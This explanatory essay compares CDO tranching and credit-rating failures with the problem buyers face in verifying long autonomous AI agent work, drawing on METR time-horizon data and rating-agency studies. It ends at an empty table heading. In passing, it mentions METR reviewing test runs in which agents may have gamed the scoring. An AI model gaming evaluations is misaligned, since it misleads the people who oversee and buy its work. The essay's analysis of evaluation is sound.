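# Where the structured-finance analogy fails for buyers of long-horizon AI work

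## What is being compared, and why does the comparison seem to fit?

Structured finance is the practice of pooling loans, bonds or mortgages and selling claims on the money they bring in. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that such securities made up more than $11 trillion of American bond debt by December 2008, about 35% of the total. Many of the investors who held them had relied on credit rating agencies to examine the loans and grade how likely each security was to pay what it promised. In 2007 and 2008 many of the best grades proved wrong.

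Buyers of long, autonomous AI work, meaning the people or organisations that commission it and decide whether to accept it, have a problem that looks much like the investors'. An AI agent can deliver, in a fraction of the time, what would take a skilled person several days. The buyer can then check the result properly, which may take nearly as much work as producing it, or accept it on some sign of quality that is easier to check. How much the buyer can learn from the events of 2008 depends on whether the same mechanism is at work in both cases, and that mechanism is better understood in the case of the securities.

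### Pooling and tranching

In a pass-through, the simplest kind of pool, every investor holds the same proportional claim, and each claim is about as risky as the average loan. A structured security instead divides the claims into layers, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first, then any mezzanine tranches, and the senior tranche last. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a structured security backed by bonds or by tranches of other securities.

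*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows the effect of the layers with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of default and pays $1 if it doesn't default, or nothing if it does. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay. The senior claim pays if at least one bond pays, so it fails only when both default. If the defaults are independent, the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The bank has created a claim that is one-tenth as likely to fail as either bond, without making the bonds themselves any safer. But if the bonds always default together, the second bond adds no protection, and the senior claim fails 10% of the time, just as each bond does.

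Real pools lie somewhere between those extremes, and a short formula covers the ground. Write p for the chance that one bond defaults and ρ for the correlation between the two defaults. For independent bonds the chance of a joint default is p². The correlation is the excess over that figure, divided by p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single default:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Coval and colleagues give this definition in a footnote. Solving it for the joint default gives

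P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is 10%, the senior tranche fails with probability 1% + 9% × ρ. The junior tranche fails if either bond does, which has probability 2p − P(both fail).

| Correlation ρ | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Each row adds up to 20% because tranching divides the pool's losses between the investors without reducing them. A higher correlation moves losses from the junior investor to the senior one, and a correlation of 0.11 is enough to double the senior tranche's risk, from 1% to about 2%. The safer a tranche looks when the bonds are assumed to be independent, the more its safety depends on that assumption, so the effect is proportionally larger for better bonds. With p at 1%, independent bonds would fail together once in 10,000 cases, and a correlation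 of 0.1 raises that to about eleven times.

Adding more bonds and repeating the process made the technique so productive. With three independent bonds of the same kind and three claims, the claims fail with probability 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two thirds of what the bank sells is safer than what it bought. A bank can also take the $1 junior claims from two separate two-bond pools, each claim with a 19% chance of failure, then pool those claims and tranche again. If all the bonds are independent, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time. A security made from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

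### Small errors in a CDO-squared

All these probabilities are estimates, and an investor needs to know what happens to a tranche when the estimates are slightly off. Coval and colleagues simulated this with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and a defaulting bond still returned half its face value. Defaults within a pool had a correlation of 0.20, and defaults in different pools were independent. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the mezzanine tranche absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest.

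On those assumptions, the mezzanine tranche earned BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and the senior tranche earned AAA, the highest grade. A second securitization pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the new pool at the same points. The mezzanine tranche of this CDO-squared also earned AAA.

If the bonds default at a rate of 7.5% instead of the 5% the model assumed, their own rating slips only a little, within the BB grades, but the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared falls from AAA to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. At a 10% default rate, that tranche loses half of its expected payoff and drops off the rating scale. An error in the correlation does similar damage. If the correlation within each pool turns out to be 0.6 and the default rate is as forecast, the same tranche loses a quarter of its expected payoff.

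With defaults at 5% and half the money recovered, the average pool loses 2.5% of its value, well below the 6% at which the mezzanine tranche starts to lose money. With defaults at 10%, the average loss is 5%, and a little bad luck can push a pool's losses past 6%. The mezzanine tranche is thin, so losses well above 6% wipe it out. Because the new pool consists entirely of these tranches, an error that brings one of them closer to losing money does the same to all 40.

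Not every AAA security was fragile. In the same simulation, doubling the default rate reduces the expected payoff of the senior tranches from the first round by only 0.01%, though their rating does fall. The three economists chose the simulation's parameters to resemble common deals, not to describe any particular market. The fragile case matters because it was common. Many CDOs of those years held tranches of mortgage-backed securities, which effectively made them CDO-squareds. Moody's, one of the large rating agencies, put the share of CDOs with other structured assets as collateral at 2.6% in 1998 and 55% in 2006.

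The outcome was about as bad as the simulation would suggest. Of 30 AAA tranches of asset-backed CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 were eventually downgraded to "junk" (below investment grade). Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded across the whole structured market in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA. CDOs of asset-backed securities accounted for about $218 billion, or 42%, of the $520 billion in crisis-related write-downs that they tabulate for financial institutions worldwide.

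### Long-horizon AI work

The other side of the comparison, long-horizon AI work, is newer and harder to define. It consists of tasks that an AI agent carries out over many steps without supervision and that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. Examples include moving a company's software to a different database and writing a market study that draws on several hundred documents.

The usual measure for such work is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human working time. The 50% time horizon is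 the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than the agent's running time, which is typically several times shorter than the time a human would need. It also doesn't measure volume, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

Progress by this measure has been so fast that the measure is becoming unreliable. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model that preceded it by two and a half months. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact figure literally because the set had few very long tasks and some of their human times were guesses. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people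 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

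For a buyer, the more serious limitation is the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, and METR says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

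Results from ordinary office work point the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that led its own capability index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates that extend METR's chart to newer models with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a published horizon how far to trust a particular delivery, even if the model is capable.

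Even if a 50% horizon is accurate, it is a poor guarantee, because work of that length fails half the time. A bond that defaulted that often would be rated about CCC, deep in the speculative grades, on the ten-year default rates that Coval and colleagues reproduce from the agency Fitch. Trying again may not help. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, and found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The buyer is then a little like a bank with a pool of risky bonds, since both have to make risky material safe enough to use.

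Verification cost is the time and money a buyer spends finding out whether work is good enough to use. It can be very low even when the work was hard. A programmer who asks for a faster sorting routine can run the old and new routines on the same data and compare them. Checking a market study that an agent wrote from a set of documents takes much more effort, because the buyer has to go back to the documents, see what the agent left out, and redo the calculations that support the conclusion. This means repeating most of the study. The buyer can also wait to see whether the work was good. The time between accepting the work and learning this is the feedback delay, and it may be years for a study that guides an investment.

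Time horizon and verification cost are different measures, though they are easy to confuse because long tasks are often expensive to check. METR's method depends on tasks that a program can score, so a rising horizon on those tasks shows how much an agent can produce when checking costs almost nothing. It doesn't show how the buyer's verification costs change.

### From a remark to five premises

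The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare AI work with structured finance in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that cheap AI labour makes human checking the scarce resource in the economy, and they support this with a model of what checking costs. They note that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks can't be judged that quickly, but the pressure to use the output remains. Under the heading of "shaky verification", they list past cases in which people could make a thing before they could check it, including quantitative analysts' deployment of CDOs before the crash of 2008 and thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could establish its long-term side effects.

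Catalini and colleagues mention CDOs only as one example in a list and don't discuss tranches. That suggests the comparison but is too little to test it. They do set one limit themselves, by contrasting "easy verification" with shaky verification. A scientist can use an AI system's protein structure or mathematical proof without understanding how the system found it, because the answer can be checked on its own.

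The comparison rests on five premises, each of which may or may not be true of a given piece of AI work.

1. Inspection is too dear. To examine the simulated CDO-squared from the ground up, an investor would have had to look into 4,000 bonds, and then work out how their defaults hang together. The counterpart for AI work is a verification cost close to the cost of production. If a cheap and decisive check exists, this premise fails.

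2. A proxy takes the place of inspection. Investors had the credit rating, and Coval and colleagues describe them as having outsourced their due diligence to the agencies. Regulators leaned on the same grades when they set how much capital a bank must hold. A buyer of AI work has a wider choice of proxies: tests that the work passes, a second AI system's review, the model's benchmark scores, or the agent's own report that everything went well. What matters is how closely the proxy follows the quality of the work, and whether it goes on doing so once people rely on it.

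3. Outcomes arrive late. Structured finance grew up in good years with few defaults, and nobody had much reason to doubt the ratings. Sales in the United States peaked at about $100 billion a quarter between late 2006 and mid-2007, just before the losses came in. On the AI side, the premise holds to the extent that feedback delay is long and the buyer goes on accepting similar work in the meantime.

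4. Failures come together. This is the ρ of the two-bond example. The mortgages inside a pool often came from the same regions and the same years, and went bad for the same reasons. With AI work there are two places to look for a correlation. One is across tasks and buyers, many of whom use the same few models. The other is within a single task, between the agent that does the work and whatever checks it, for a check adds little if it tends to miss exactly the errors that the agent makes.

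5. The seller gains from the buyer's ignorance. Banks earned fees on every deal, and the agencies took their pay from the sellers whose securities they graded. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar pull in AI services. If buyers cannot tell carefully checked output from careless output, they will not pay extra for the careful kind, and the cheap kind drives it out.

Each premise supports a different part of the comparison, so the comparison may still hold in part if one of them fails. If inspection is inexpensive, buyers will check the work and hardly any problem remains. If outcomes arrive quickly, a buyer relying on a bad proxy may still accept bad work, but not for long. The amount of damage depends on how correlated the failures are. When they are uncorrelated, a buyer with many tasks can treat them as a running expense, much as a bank does with ordinary bad loans.

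The seller's incentive is the premise least necessary to the mechanics of the 2008 crisis, though people tend to cite it first. The simulation by Coval and colleagues includes no dishonest party. In it, a AAA tranche loses half its expected payoff because a default rate that everyone had estimated at 5% was actually 10%.

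## What can buyers learn from repeated tasks and quick results?

The premise that outcomes arrive late looks like the weakest of the five for AI work. An investor who bought a senior tranche in 2006 made one large decision and waited to learn whether it was right. A company that uses an AI agent to repair faults in its software may accept twenty repairs a week, and its users will usually notice a bad one within days. The company can start with small jobs and hand over bigger ones as the results come in. If the agent does poor work, the company can stop using it and lose only some days of work, whereas an investor who had second thoughts in late 2007 still held the securities. The company can also test the agent on jobs to which it already knows the answer, but an investor could not test a ten-year bond this way.

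If all this holds, the buyer can rely on experience instead of a rating or a full inspection. Whether it holds depends on what the buyer sees after accepting the work, and how soon.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists have standard terms for when a buyer can judge quality. Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, separated search qualities, which a consumer can judge before buying, from experience qualities, which a consumer can judge only through use. The fit of a dress is a search quality because a shopper can try it on. The taste of a brand of tinned tuna is an experience quality because the shopper has to buy a tin to find out. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which the buyer can't judge even in normal use. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same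 afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

Buyers can learn about some parts of an AI job before accepting it, some only through use, and some perhaps never. When an agent moves a company's software to a different database, the company can check whether the program runs before accepting the work. It learns whether the program is fast enough in the first busy month. If the agent dropped a few hundred old customer records, the company may never find out unless someone checks. Forty migrations that seemed successful are therefore good evidence that the agent's next one will run and be fast enough, but almost no evidence that it will keep every record.

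A senior tranche is technically an experience good, since the holder eventually learns whether it pays, but one outcome reveals very little about its quality. On the historical corporate bond rates that Coval and colleagues reproduce, a AAA bond has a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years, and a BBB− bond has a 7.26% chance. Both will probably survive the decade, so seeing one bond do so multiplies the odds that it was AAA rather than BBB− by only 0.998/0.927, or about 1.08. The buyer of AI work learns faster, partly because bad agents fail so often. If one agent fails 5% of the time and another fails 50% of the time, a single good result multiplies the odds in favour of the better agent by 1.9, and ten good results in a row multiply them by about 600.

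### Repeat purchase as a discipline on sellers

Experience can also change what sellers do. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a seller has reason to keep a promise of good quality that no court enforces if customers pay a price above cost and keep coming back. A seller who cheats saves some money, but loses the profit on those customers' future purchases when they find out and leave.

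Suppose that a seller earns a profit of m a year on good work and could save a further s a year by delivering bad work that looks good. Customers find out after d years and never return. The honest seller earns m indefinitely, while the cheat earns m + s for d years and then nothing. At an interest rate of r, honesty pays better if

m ≥ s × ((1 + r)^d − 1)

Klein and Leffler assume that customers discover poor quality after a single period, but the profit needed to keep a seller honest depends heavily on how long discovery takes. At 10% interest, if customers find out within a week, a profit of 0.2% of what the seller could save by cutting quality is enough. If they take a year, the profit has to be 10% of the saving, and if they take five years, 61%. For a credence quality, which customers may never be able to judge, no profit is large enough. In AI services, the seller might save by running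 a cheaper model or by letting the agent spend less effort on checking its own work.

The rating agencies had a lot to lose. Coval and colleagues report that Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from structured products and 32% from rating corporate bonds, its traditional business. When the ratings failed, the agencies' structured-finance revenue disappeared almost immediately and their share prices fell by half. Customers left, as the theory predicts, but only after they had bought the securities. And to the extent that the agencies believed their own estimates, the threat of losing customers could not have led them to correct errors they didn't know about.

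That limit matters even more for AI work, because when an agent misreads a document, usually nobody has decided to cheat. Repeated tasks then help the buyer mainly by showing how often the agent fails, and the buyer can use simple statistics to work out how many results are needed to estimate that rate.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every task has the same unknown probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that n tasks all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because with any higher rate a clean record would be rarer than one in twenty:

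(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a buyer sees no failures in n tasks, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Sixty tasks without a failure therefore put the rate below 5%. At twenty software repairs a week, that takes three weeks. To support the same bound, the buyer needs 93 tasks if one fails and 124 if two fail.

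To confirm the AAA default rate of 0.19% in this way, an investor would have needed to hold about 1,600 bonds for ten years each without one default. If the true rate were exactly 0.19%, 1,600 bonds would produce three defaults on average, so even an investor whose bonds matched their grade would probably fail to confirm it. Coval and colleagues note that the ten investment grades all have annual default rates between 0.02% and 0.75%, and that separating them takes "a striking degree of precision". Most buyers of AI work need far less precision, at least where a failure wastes only an afternoon.

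Agents reach a failure rate of 5% only on fairly short tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, found that the horizon for 80% success is roughly a fifth as long as the one for 50%. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so these two points determine the rest. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the curve gives 80% success at 2.4 hours, 95% at about 24 minutes and 99% at three and a half minutes.

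The last two figures are extrapolations and could be far off, especially since Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Even so, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each task has only about a one in 700,000 chance of completing sixty without a failure. On long tasks, the buyer quickly learns that the agent fails fairly often. That is useful to know, but it doesn't identify which deliveries are bad. If the failures do little harm and become obvious in use, the buyer can accept the failure rate. Otherwise the buyer still has to inspect each piece of work.

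### Why frequent buying misled investors

Investors in structured securities were also repeat buyers. By mid-2007, 37,000 structured issues in the United States had the top rating, according to Coval and colleagues. An investor who had seen none of them fail, and who treated each as a separate trial, would have estimated a failure rate below 0.01%.

The mistake is assuming independence. Whether the mortgage securities paid depended heavily on the housing market, so a quiet year with thousands of issues was still only one observation of that market. After five quiet years, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a bad year is 45% (using the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for such a small n). After thirty, it is about 10%. Here n has to be the number of separate occasions on which things could have gone wrong, however many securities the investor bought on each.

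Another flaw in the agencies' record was that most of it came from grading the bonds of single companies, which they had done for about a century. They could assess each of those companies separately, without asking whether several would default together, but the grade of a senior tranche depended on how likely joint defaults were. Issuers nevertheless wanted their securities rated on the familiar scale, and Coval and colleagues write that this created "an illusion of comparability" with ordinary bonds.

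A buyer of AI work can make both mistakes on a small scale. Suppose an agent has processed sixty invoices from one supplier without an error. These are sixty trials of whether it makes random errors, but only one trial of whether there are layouts it can't read, because all sixty invoices have the same layout. The second kind of failure is a realistic concern, since METR's results for GPT-5 showed that an agent can fail every time on some tasks and never fail on others of similar length. The buyer has therefore learned a lot about how the agent handles this supplier's invoices, but not much about how it would handle the next supplier's.

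### Longer tasks mean fewer and later results

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year. At that rate, a buyer who always assigns the longest tasks agents can do would go from one-hour to seven-hour tasks in a year. If the total work stays at 600 human hours a year, the number of results falls from 600 to about 86. The best upper bound on the failure rate that a record with no failures can support then rises from 0.5% to 3.5%, so the buyer knows less about how reliable the agents are even though they have improved.

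METR has the same problem, even though it specializes in measuring agents. The January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the rest have estimated times. The revision considerably narrowed the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5, but the estimate of 5 hours and 20 minutes still had a confidence interval of just under 3 hours to about 12 hours.

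*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The public record is therefore better evidence that agents are improving than of how long a task a buyer can safely hand over today.

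Delay makes the shortage worse, because a result that arrives after the developer has replaced the model is evidence about the old model. Suppose a version stays in use for V weeks, the buyer accepts k tasks a week, and each outcome becomes known after D weeks. The buyer sees k × (V − D) outcomes while the version is current, and none if D is longer than V. METR published its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 five months apart, so 22 weeks is a reasonable value for V, though perhaps a high one, since there was a 5.1 generation in between. The other figures in the table are illustrative.

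| Work | Tasks a week | Time until the outcome is known | Outcomes known within 22 weeks | Upper bound on failures if all are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small software repairs | 20 | less than a day | about 440 | 0.7% |
| Routine data reports | 5 | 2 weeks | 100 | 3% |
| Sales forecasts for the next quarter | 1 | 12 weeks | 10 | 26% |
| Studies that guide an investment | 1 | a year or more | 0 | none |

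In the last row, the buyer has also accepted about fifty studies before hearing anything about the first. If the agent has made the same mistake throughout, all of them contain it. Investors were in a similar position in 2007, when the losses began just after sales had peaked.

### When the model changes

Some of what a buyer has learned about an agent still applies when a new version comes out. Newer models are usually better on average, so a buyer who was satisfied with the old one has some reason to expect to be satisfied with the next. But the buyer's knowledge of where the agent goes wrong may not carry over.

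METR's evaluations suggest that upgrades can be uneven. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". A buyer whose work depends on nuanced instructions can't conclude much from that judgment.

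Buyers can make rough use of an old version's record by counting each old result as a fraction of a new one. At a quarter weight, 200 clean tasks under the old version count as 50 under the new one and support an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate. The weight is a guess, though, and a buyer who sets it too high is assuming that the two models are more alike than they are.

A better method is to keep a collection of past tasks and run the new model on them. The buyer already knows the results and doesn't have to wait for them again. For example, a forecast that took 12 weeks to score the first time can be scored at once the second time, provided that the agent can't look up what happened. Investors couldn't run such a test, since nobody could issue the mortgages of 2005 again under different rules. This may be the most valuable protection that repetition gives the buyer of AI work, but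 it takes time. METR's runs, about a thousand for each model, take at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring. The method also assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it does at work.

An agent's performance can change when the software around it changes, even if the model stays the same. When METR moved its tests to a different software framework, it compared five models under both. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old one. METR took this as reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A company that moves its agent to new tools should therefore expect part of the agent's track record to be out of date.

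### Success that does not carry over

Reliability may differ most between types of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents are speeding up AI research, describes the agents' performance as still uneven. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks that employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

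An average over such different tasks depends mostly on the mix. Suppose that an agent succeeds at 80% of routine monitoring jobs and 25% of difficult coding jobs. If a buyer's work is four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth coding, the agent succeeds 69% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, the same agent succeeds 36% of the time. METR's estimates also shift when the tasks change. Its January revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the one for a version of GPT-4 by 57%, and METR attributes such changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to random noise.

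A buyer who keeps separate records can learn about a gap that large very quickly. Ten tasks of each type are usually enough. An agent with an 80% success rate gets at least six out of ten right about 97% of the time, while an agent with a 25% rate does so only 2% of the time. But repetition helps only if the buyer can tell a success from a failure, and OpenAI's earlier report, from September, suggests that this is often hard even for experts. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that the report's success charts exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 60 tasks in 100 succeed, 20 fail and 20 remain unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 75%, when the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The unclear cases are also the most likely to involve credence qualities, so the record omits the cases the buyer most needs to know about.

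Tasks counted as successes can also involve a good deal of human help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports from the same September document that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A record of supervised work like this is weak evidence of what the agent would do alone.

A first success can mislead even within one type of task. Suppose an agent gets 97% of a set of small jobs right on a single try, but only 85% of those jobs come out right on every repeated try and every slightly different version.

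If the different versions are no harder than the originals, the agent must succeed 80% of the time on the other 15% of jobs, since 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.80 is 0.97. So a buyer who tries one of the unreliable jobs once will probably see a good result and move on. It is safer to try a task several times, with small changes, before trusting an agent with it.

Feedback also affects how good the agents become. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. This is easiest when a program can score each attempt immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify. So where results are slow or disputed,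 the agent has had less useful practice, and the buyer has less evidence about it.

METR's November update included some of this slower work. Besides designing evaluations, the models had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance. On evaluation design, METR now places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, although its staff found none of the designs useful. The bar may be lower than usefulness, or the two statements may cover different sets of models. Either way there has been progress, but a buyer would have little basis for deciding whether to rely on the next design. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

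A buyer who trusts an agent's market study because the agent has repaired software well for months is repeating a mistake investors made. They trusted rating agencies on structured products because of the agencies' record on corporate bonds. The repairs gave the buyer hundreds of quick results, but only about software repair, and the study may not produce its first result for years.

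## Is there a rating agency for AI work?

A buyer whose own records are too sparse to judge by can rely on somebody else's judgment, as investors relied on credit ratings. AI has no equivalent of Moody's, so no single bad grade can mislead every buyer at once. But investors in 2006 didn't depend on a single agency either. Three large ones, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, graded structured securities, and more than 80% of the tranches that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined had grades from at least two of them. The number of agencies mattered less than how they worked. They used similar models, the sellers paid their fees, and lawmakers and fund managers had written their grades into the rules on what investors could hold.

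### Why a second rating added so little

Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches that 534 CDOs held as collateral. S&P and Fitch gave the same initial grade to 81% of the tranches they both rated, and the correlations between the agencies' grades were all above 0.96. A second grade therefore seldom gave an investor much new information, though the agreement isn't a fault in itself, because agencies that judge well should agree.

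Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the seller of a security pays for its rating and chooses who provides it. The seller can therefore hire whichever agency is most generous, a practice called "ratings shopping". *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes a process that made this easy for the banks that put CDOs together. The banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

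Shopping can produce misleading grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose that a pool's true default rate is 5% and that three agencies estimate it without bias, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ. The seller publishes only the lowest estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r with one another, the published figure is too low on average by

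0.85 × σ × √(1 − r)

An investor who insisted on seeing all three estimates and took their average would remove this bias. The average would still have a typical error of

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/3)

With σ at one percentage point, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between the agencies' errors | Average of the lowest estimate (truth: 5%) | Typical error when the investor averages all three |
|---|---|---|
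| 0 | 4.15% | 0.58 points |
| 0.5 | 4.40% | 0.82 points |
| 0.9 | 4.73% | 0.97 points |

When the agencies think alike, the seller gains less from shopping because the ratings vary less. But the investor also gains less from seeing every estimate. If the agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging all three estimates reduces the typical error by only about 3% compared with a single agency's. Requiring several ratings is therefore a good remedy for shopping but does little to correct a mistake that all the agencies share.

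Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping in downgrades up to January 2008. After they controlled for the type of security and its date of issue, tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and their downgrades were more severe. Among AAA tranches, those with one rating were 13.8 points more likely to be downgraded than those with two, although this gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant in another version of the analysis. Without controls, the pattern was reversed, with 12.8% of tranches with one rating downgraded, compared with 21.8% of those with three, possibly because investors demanded more ratings for securities that were harder to judge.

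They call this suggestive evidence of shopping, but they doubt that shopping caused the collapse, because most tranches had two or three ratings. That seems right, but as they acknowledge, if a seller can threaten to drop one of two agencies, both may become lenient. A security with two ratings may then be no safer from shopping than a security with one.

S&P had provided about 70% of the single ratings. Its model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which is the row of the two-bond table most favourable to anyone selling a senior tranche. Analysts at the bank Wachovia called the assumption "outdated and implausible" and were not surprised that S&P dominated the publicly rated part of that market.

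The final grades could be more generous than even the models allowed. Griffin and Tang used one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare the share of each deal that the agency's model would have graded AAA with the share that actually received the grade. The actual share was larger by 12.1 percentage points on average. The gap was widest in the fifth of deals where the model supported the least AAA. There, the model supported AAA for 42.6% of the deal, and the agency approved 69.4%. Insurance, the manager's experience and other plausible reasons didn't explain the adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later did worse.

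The same agency also applied a looser standard than the one it published. In more than nine out of ten deals before April 2007, the AAA tranche met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, these tranches would have been rated BBB on average. It isn't clear from the data why the analysts made the adjustments, and a regulator that searched more than two million emails found little evidence of misconduct beyond a few embarrassing messages. The motive hardly mattered to investors, because either way the grade looked like a model's output when the correlation between the model's AAA share and the actual share was only 0.49.

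### Ratings as rules and as raw material

Investors who distrusted the ratings could not always act on their doubts. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) cites a count of more than 100 federal laws and 50 regulations in the United States that incorporated credit ratings. It also cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers and 78% of European ones worked under a rule setting a minimum rating for what they could buy. Banks could hold much less capital against highly rated securities.

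Such rules create demand for the grade itself, whether or not it is accurate. Benmelech and Dlugosz give the example of an investor who may hold only investment-grade securities. This investor can't buy a B-rated corporate loan, but can buy a AAA tranche backed by a pool of B-rated loans. The rule was meant to keep the investor away from risky borrowers, but it gave banks a reason to repackage their loans.

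MacKenzie focuses mainly on how the agencies divided the work. He interviewed people in the market and found that each agency had one group for mortgage-backed and similar securities and another for CDOs. The mortgage specialists had traditionally worried most about borrowers repaying early, and the CDO specialists about companies defaulting together. When banks began to build CDOs out of mortgage securities, the CDO group at all three agencies took the mortgage group's ratings as given, without examining the mortgages themselves, and analysed the structure on top largely as if it were an ordinary CDO.

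This also weakened a check that had worked before. The investors who used to buy the lower tranches of mortgage securities were sensitive to risk because they would lose money early. MacKenzie argues that these investors stopped acting as gatekeepers once CDOs bought those tranches instead.

AI work can have the same layers. Suppose one agent compiles five sets of data, a reviewer approves each, and a second agent writes a market study from them. The study's reviewer will tend to treat the data as settled. If each set has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, and the errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one set is wrong. A review of the study's reasoning alone won't find the error.

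### Who judges AI, and what they examine

Many people and organisations judge AI, but most of them don't examine what the buyer receives.

| Judge | What it examines | Main limit for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
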